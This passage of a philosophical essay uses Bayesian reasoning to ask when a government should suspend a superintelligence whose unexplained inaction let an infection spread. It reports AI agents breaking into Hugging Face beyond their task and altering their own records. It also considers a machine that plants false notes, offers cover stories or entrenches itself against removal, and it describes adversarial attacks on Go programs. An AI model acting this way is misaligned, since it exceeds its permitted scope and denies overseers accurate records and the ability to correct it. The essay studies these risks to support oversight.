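Some cases fit two accounts, as when a machine cares little about the town and also misjudges the infection. Such a case counts as O here, because the government would worry more about the machine's aims than its mistake. R applies only if the machine held back because of the good reason. If it ignored the town and a flood elsewhere happened to make that the right decision, the case is still O.

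O does not require malice. It resembles Draper's hypothesis of indifference, except that under O a mind is in charge and has some other aim. Perhaps training left the superintelligence with the aim of keeping the reported national infection rate low, and one small town hardly affects that rate.

The government would respond differently to each account. It might do nothing if R is true, buy refrigerators if L is true, repair and retest the machine if M is true, and take disease control away from the machine if O is true.

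### Intelligence hides reasons and power removes them

God has unlimited intelligence and power, so philosophers of religion rarely need to ask what each contributes. A machine's intelligence and power can vary separately, and each has a different effect on what we can infer from its unexplained permissions.

The more intelligent a machine is, the harder a justifying reason is to see, because the machine can plan further ahead and follow longer chains of causes. But greater power makes such a reason less likely to exist, because a more powerful machine faces fewer shortages that force trade-offs. God would have to permit a harm for the sake of a good only if the harm were logically necessary for it, whereas a machine can also be justified in permitting a harm because it has too few teams, too little vaccine or too little time.

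These trade-offs quickly become rare as the machine's power grows. Suppose that emergencies elsewhere arise at random, three a week on average, that each occupies one medical team for the week, and that the town also needs one team. If the machine has three teams, then in about 58% of weeks it can't help the town without abandoning another emergency. With five teams this falls to about 18%, and with eight to about 1%. If the machine had eight teams, emergencies elsewhere would rarely explain its failure to help the town, however much more intelligent than us it was.

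Greater intelligence can also remove reasons for permitting harm. A better planner may find an alternative that nobody else would have thought of, such as a route that lets one team serve two places. So although a very intelligent machine's reasons would be harder to see, it might need to permit fewer harms.

The machine's defenders should therefore be careful about claiming that it could stop any epidemic in the world, because that rules out most of the practical trade-offs that could have justified letting this one spread. The claim that it thinks in ways nobody can follow is more useful to them, since it helps explain why the inquiry found no reason.

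People can also often recognise practical limits. An official can understand a flooded road or a broken refrigerator without understanding the machine's mind. If L is true, a competent inquiry should usually find the obstacle. It might fail if the obstacle was inside the machine, such as a software rule that blocked the order without leaving a record.

### Working through the evidence

Rowe and Wykstra did not need a list like this. The figures below are stipulated. Suppose that before the inquiry, an official thought the machine probably had a good reason and gave R a probability of .6, L .2, and M and O .1 each. The inquiry then found neither a justifying reason nor an obstacle that would excuse the machine. Later it formally asked the machine for an explanation and got no answer.

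| | R | L | M | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inquiry | .60 | .20 | .10 | .10 |
| Chance that the inquiry finds nothing | .8 | .2 | .9 | .9 |
| After it finds nothing | .69 | .06 | .13 | .13 |
| Chance that the machine stays silent when asked | .2 | .1 | .5 | .7 |
| After it stays silent | .46 | .02 | .22 | .30 |

The chance of finding nothing is high for R because of the cognitive gap, and low for L because obstacles tend to leave traces. It is .9 rather than 1 for M and O because investigators sometimes find an excuse unrelated to what the machine did. As for silence, a machine with a good reason would usually give it, and one that had met an obstacle would have little cause to hide it. A machine that had made a mistake might honestly report what it had believed, or the same fault might stop it from answering. A machine with other aims would often have something to hide.

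Suppose there are 1,000 outbreaks like this one. The machine had a justifying reason (R) in 600 of them, and the inquiry finds nothing in 480 of those. It also finds nothing in 40 of the 200 cases of L, 90 of the 100 cases of M and 90 of the 100 cases of O. Of the 700 cases in which it finds nothing, 480 are therefore cases of R, or .69. When the inquiry asks for an explanation in those 700 cases, the machine stays silent in 208: 96 cases of R, 4 of L, 45 of M and 63 of O. The share that are cases of R is then 96 out of 208, or .46.

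R went up when the inquiry found no reason because that result was slightly more likely if R was true than it was on average across the four accounts. L lowered the average because the result was so unlikely if L was true. In Perrine and Wykstra's form of the rule for updating probabilities, a hypothesis's new probability is its old one multiplied by a quotient, which is the probability of the evidence on that hypothesis divided by the probability of the evidence overall. The inquiry had a .8 chance of finding nothing if R was true and a .7 chance overall, so R's quotient is .8/.7, or about 1.14.

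If we set L aside and assume that the machine could have stopped the infection, the failed search does count against R, but only slightly, lowering its probability from .75 to .73. The machine's refusal to answer then lowers it to .47, so on these figures the official learns far more from the refusal than from months of searching.

The .2 in the second step has to be the chance of silence in cases of R where the search fails, not in all cases of R. A reason that the machine must keep secret is probably also one that the inquiry would fail to find, so the cases where the search fails may include an unusually large share of reasons that call for silence. An official who estimated the .2 from the machine's whole record of answers would probably set it too low.

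### Changing the figures

Someone else could reasonably choose other inputs. This table shows what the official would conclude, after both the failed search and the silence, if she changed one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | R | L | M | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | .46 | .02 | .22 | .30 |
| A wider cognitive gap: the inquiry would miss 99% of justifying reasons | .51 | .02 | .19 | .27 |
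| A more powerful machine: she starts at .4, 0, .3 and .3 | .16 | .00 | .35 | .49 |
| Good reasons often require secrecy: the chance of silence on R is .6 | .72 | .01 | .11 | .16 |
| A machine with other aims usually has a cover story: the chance of silence on O is .1 | .62 | .03 | .29 | .06 |
| All four accounts predict the evidence equally well | .60 | .20 | .10 | .10 |

Widening the cognitive gap adds surprisingly little support for R, the claim that something justified the machine's inaction. If its defenders raise the chance of our missing a good reason from .8 to .99, the probability of R rises by only five percentage points, because that chance was already high. They would raise it much more by showing that good reasons often require secrecy. Making the machine more powerful lowers the probability of R considerably, since someone who thinks the machine had plenty of teams should start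 out less confident in R.

In the fifth row, the machine's silence makes it very unlikely that it has other aims. A clever machine that had other aims and wanted to keep people's trust would have invented a respectable explanation, as anyone who worries about Bostrom's treacherous turn should expect. Silence therefore suggests a mistake or a good reason the machine could not disclose. So critics who call the machine a master of deception can't also treat its failure to offer an excuse as a sign of bad aims.

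In the last row, the official ends with the figures she started with, because every quotient is 1 when each account gives the evidence the same probability, whether .9 or .1. If the machine's superiority only makes the four accounts predict the same evidence, it is not evidence for or against the machine, although defenders sometimes talk as if it excused the machine and critics as if it made the machine more sinister. The official would have to defend her starting figures on other grounds, such as how the builders trained the machine and what they found when they tested it.

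The starting figure for O would be lower if intelligence and goodness go together. Danaher has some sympathy for this view because, if there are objective moral truths, a more intelligent agent is more likely to discover them and act on them. He also mentions Swinburne's argument that a being who knew everything might have to be perfectly good. But an agent can know what morality requires and not be moved by it, as is true of many intelligent people. So it would be rash to lower O very far without evidence about the particular machine.

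### One policy for many permissions

R covers any justifying reason, and defenders may not want to look for a separate reason for each harm. A policy of leaving people free to run their own affairs could justify many permissions at once.

Writers on superintelligence have proposed policies of this kind. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes a beneficial superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and disappears once nobody needs it. The essay's reasons are that people are happier when they steer their own lives, and that it is painful to have others act on your behalf because they think they know better.

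*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* starts from the question of what people should do with an artificial superintelligence (ASI) if they can give it the aims they want. The title refers to the night-watchman state, a government that protects people from violence and theft and otherwise leaves them alone. An ASI with those duties would permit countless bad marriages and failed businesses, all for the same reason, which is that preventing them is outside its duties.

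Such a policy works much better if people know about it in advance. *Free to Optimize* asks why courts bind themselves to precedent when later judges should know more than earlier ones. Part of the answer is that people can plan their lives only if they can predict what the courts will do. A comment under *Free to Optimize* observes that we can predict judges because we think much as they do, and that a world of meddling gods cleverer than us would be harder to predict. It also proposes that one person should be able to read the whole law within a month.

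If a machine published a policy that short, people could check whether a given permission fell under it. They would know the reason before the harm occurred, so the permission would not be unexplained. The policy would also limit how much evidence a long run of similar harms could add up to, because they would all have one cause. But this would require the policy to be good and the machine to be following it.

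The policy fits some harms much better than others. A climber who dies on a mountain she chose to climb was running her own affairs, and so was a man who loses his savings in a failed restaurant, though his children may also have lost something. Parents who refuse a vaccine for their baby are a harder case, because the baby bears the risk of their choice. When an infection kills infants whose parents wanted every protection for them, nobody has chosen the harm, and the machine respects nobody's freedom by letting it continue.

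Defenders could answer that the machine was respecting the local health officers' freedom. This is the best version of the policy for the outbreak case, and it would be a serious reason if the country had reserved such decisions for those officers. But the country had handed disease control to the machine. A family that hires a night nurse has exercised its freedom by hiring her, and she doesn't respect that freedom by sitting still when the patient stops breathing. The machine could also have warned the officers, offered them its teams and left the decision to them.

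A good machine with a policy of leaving people alone will do the same as an indifferent machine in a wide range of cases, so even thousands of permitted bankruptcies wouldn't show which kind of machine permitted them. The inquiry should look at cases in which the policy calls for action, such as an epidemic that overwhelms the local officers, because an indifferent machine might not act then.

### How a superhuman player blunders

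The history of computer Go gives a reason to think that a machine far more intelligent than any official could still make a mistake that an official would have avoided. This is a reason not to set M close to zero just because the machine is more intelligent.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go and far better than any human player. They trained a second program solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

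The second program played Go so poorly that amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo detected too late. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. According to the researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo still estimated that it was very likely to win for many moves after its position was beyond saving.

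A system can therefore be much better than people on average and still make blunders that people would see. The earlier experiment with AlphaZero showed that a superhuman program's moves can also be good when grandmasters don't understand them. A baffling decision by a superior player might be a blunder or a good move, and in Go we usually find out which by playing on. The families in the town can't find out that way, but when the machine's inaction looks to them like a plain mistake, its intelligence alone doesn't show that they are wrong.

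We can't infer from these games how large M should be. The researchers were searching for a weakness and could run KataGo on any position they liked, so the 97% doesn't measure how often it blundered in ordinary play. A hostile government might study a machine for weaknesses in the same way. An infection doesn't, but an unfamiliar disease could accidentally create the sort of situation that the machine had never met in training.

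Under M, the machine's own answer is also less helpful than one might hope. If the inquiry could have asked KataGo about its ring of stones, an honest reply would have been that nothing was wrong. A superintelligence that had overlooked something could sincerely explain in detail why waiting had been right, and the explanation would contain the same oversight.

Fixing a known mistake may not fix the weakness behind it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for Go programs. The first trained KataGo on positions from the original attack. KataGo then never lost to the original attacker, but the researchers retrained that attacker, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had used, and the retrained attacker won 92% of its games. The second defence put a program through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for new weaknesses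 and the program learned to resist them. A newly trained attacker beat the final version 81% of the time at a moderate level of search. The third defence used a different type of neural network, which was vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

The defences gave some protection. For instance, the program that had been through nine rounds was harder to beat when it searched more deeply. But most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues note that the programs learned to deal with one variation and then failed against the next, though people find them all about equally easy to handle.

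If the inquiry decides that the outbreak was a mistake, the builders will probably retrain the machine on the records of this infection and show that it now responds correctly. That would be weak evidence that it is safe. A better test would be to let an independent team look for new outbreaks that it mishandles, with as much time and computing power as they can get.

### Looking at the records

Mistakes and bad aims can lead to the same inaction. Knowing what the machine was doing while the infection spread would help the inquiry tell them apart. An investigation in August 2026 gives some idea of how much the inquiry might learn.

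In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and a researcher from another organisation, Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents at work, including the reasoning the agents wrote along the way, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

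From this material, METR concluded that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to find out how the program that marked their test worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents' written reasoning also showed that they knew the break-in was outside their assigned task, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain it. Someone who saw only the attack from outside could not have established either point.

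Similar records could change the official's figures a lot. Suppose the inquiry finds notes from the first day in which the machine expects the infection to die out by itself. If M is true, the chance of finding such notes is .6, and on each of the other accounts it is .05. Finding them would raise M from .22 to .77. But a machine with other aims might have planted the notes. If it would do so 30% of the time, M would rise only to .53, and O would be at .37.

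METR's investigators faced the same kind of problem. Some agents had altered parts of their own records. The investigators found only small, obvious alterations, but could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones. Most of the records were also missing a small amount of activity.

The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which made errors that took some time to notice. The investigators add that these agents could have misled them on purpose, but say they saw no sign of it. People investigating a superintelligence would have more records to read and would need machines even more. They would at least want machines that the superintelligence had not built and could not contact.

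OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, though it and METR agreed on the questions. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published version, but METR states that all important redactions were mentioned. A government inquiry could avoid some of this by legally controlling the records from the start.

METR wants investigations to go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the misconduct. Answers to both questions would help distinguish M from O. A machine that had misjudged one infection would probably respond well when the facts are clear, while one that gave poor towns little weight would probably neglect them even then. METR expects a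 full investigation to take weeks or months, and the government has to decide who controls the medical teams in the meantime.

### Suspending the machine before the answer is known

Wykstra and Perrine required a probability of .99 because they wanted to know when evidence could bring an undecided person to believe something. The government instead has to choose between leaving the machine in charge and taking away some of its powers while the inquiry continues, and it can be right to act on a possibility without believing it. Hospitals sometimes stop a surgeon from operating after several unexplained deaths, even though they haven't concluded that the surgeon is to blame.

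How probable a fault has to be depends on what the government would lose by each kind of error. Call the machine unsound if M or O is true, and let p be the probability that it is. Let C be the cost of suspending a sound machine, and H the harm that suspension would prevent if the machine is unsound, after subtracting the good it would still have done. Suspension is worthwhile if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that

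p > C / (C + H)

If H is three times C, the government should suspend the machine once p is above .25. If H is nine times C, the threshold is .1. The threshold would reach .99 only if suspending a sound machine did 99 times as much harm as suspending an unsound one would prevent.

In the official's calculation, p is the sum of the probabilities of M and O. It started at .20, rose to .26 after the failed search and reached .52 when the machine stayed silent. With a threshold of .25, she would have been right to leave the machine in charge at first and, by a narrow margin, to suspend it as soon as the search failed, even though she still thought it .69 likely that the machine had a good reason.

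The government could also suspend the machine partially, by leaving it running but requiring a person to approve any decision to withhold help from a town. Suppose that over the months of the inquiry, fully suspending the machine would cause 300 deaths if it is sound and prevent 900 if it is unsound. Requiring approval would cause 20 deaths through delay if it is sound and prevent 600 if it is unsound. This table shows the expected number of lives saved, compared with leaving the machine in full control.

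| | p = .20, before the inquiry | p = .26, after the failed search | p = .52, after the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full suspension | −60 | 9 | 323 |
| Human approval | 104 | 139 | 302 |

On these invented figures, the government should require approval as soon as it learns of the outbreak, before the inquiry reports. Full suspension becomes the better choice only when p passes about .48. Destroying the machine would require much stronger evidence than either, because nobody could undo it if the machine turned out to be sound.

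Even a suspension can hinder an inquiry. METR's investigators could not question the model most involved in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and closed it to its own researchers as well. That may have been prudent, since the model had helped break into another company's systems. If the government can do so safely, it should take the medical teams away from the superintelligence and keep a copy that investigators can question and test.

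A low threshold creates problems that the table leaves out. If the machine knows that it will lose its powers whenever it permits a harm that people can't explain, it has a reason to prevent visible harms even when this allows larger hidden ones, or to prepare explanations that sound good. Even a well-meaning machine has this reason if it thinks the country would be worse off without it. An enemy could also try to get a trustworthy machine switched off by arranging an outbreak that looked like negligence. The government can reduce these problems by keeping suspensions short and partial, and by restoring the machine's powers when it is cleared.

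Waiting for more certainty is also dangerous, because the government may lose the power to suspend the machine. A machine with other aims could use the months of the inquiry to make itself harder to remove, and even a sound one becomes harder to replace as people forget how to do its work. The more powerful the machine is, the less plausible it is that it had to let the infection spread, and the less time the government may have to act.
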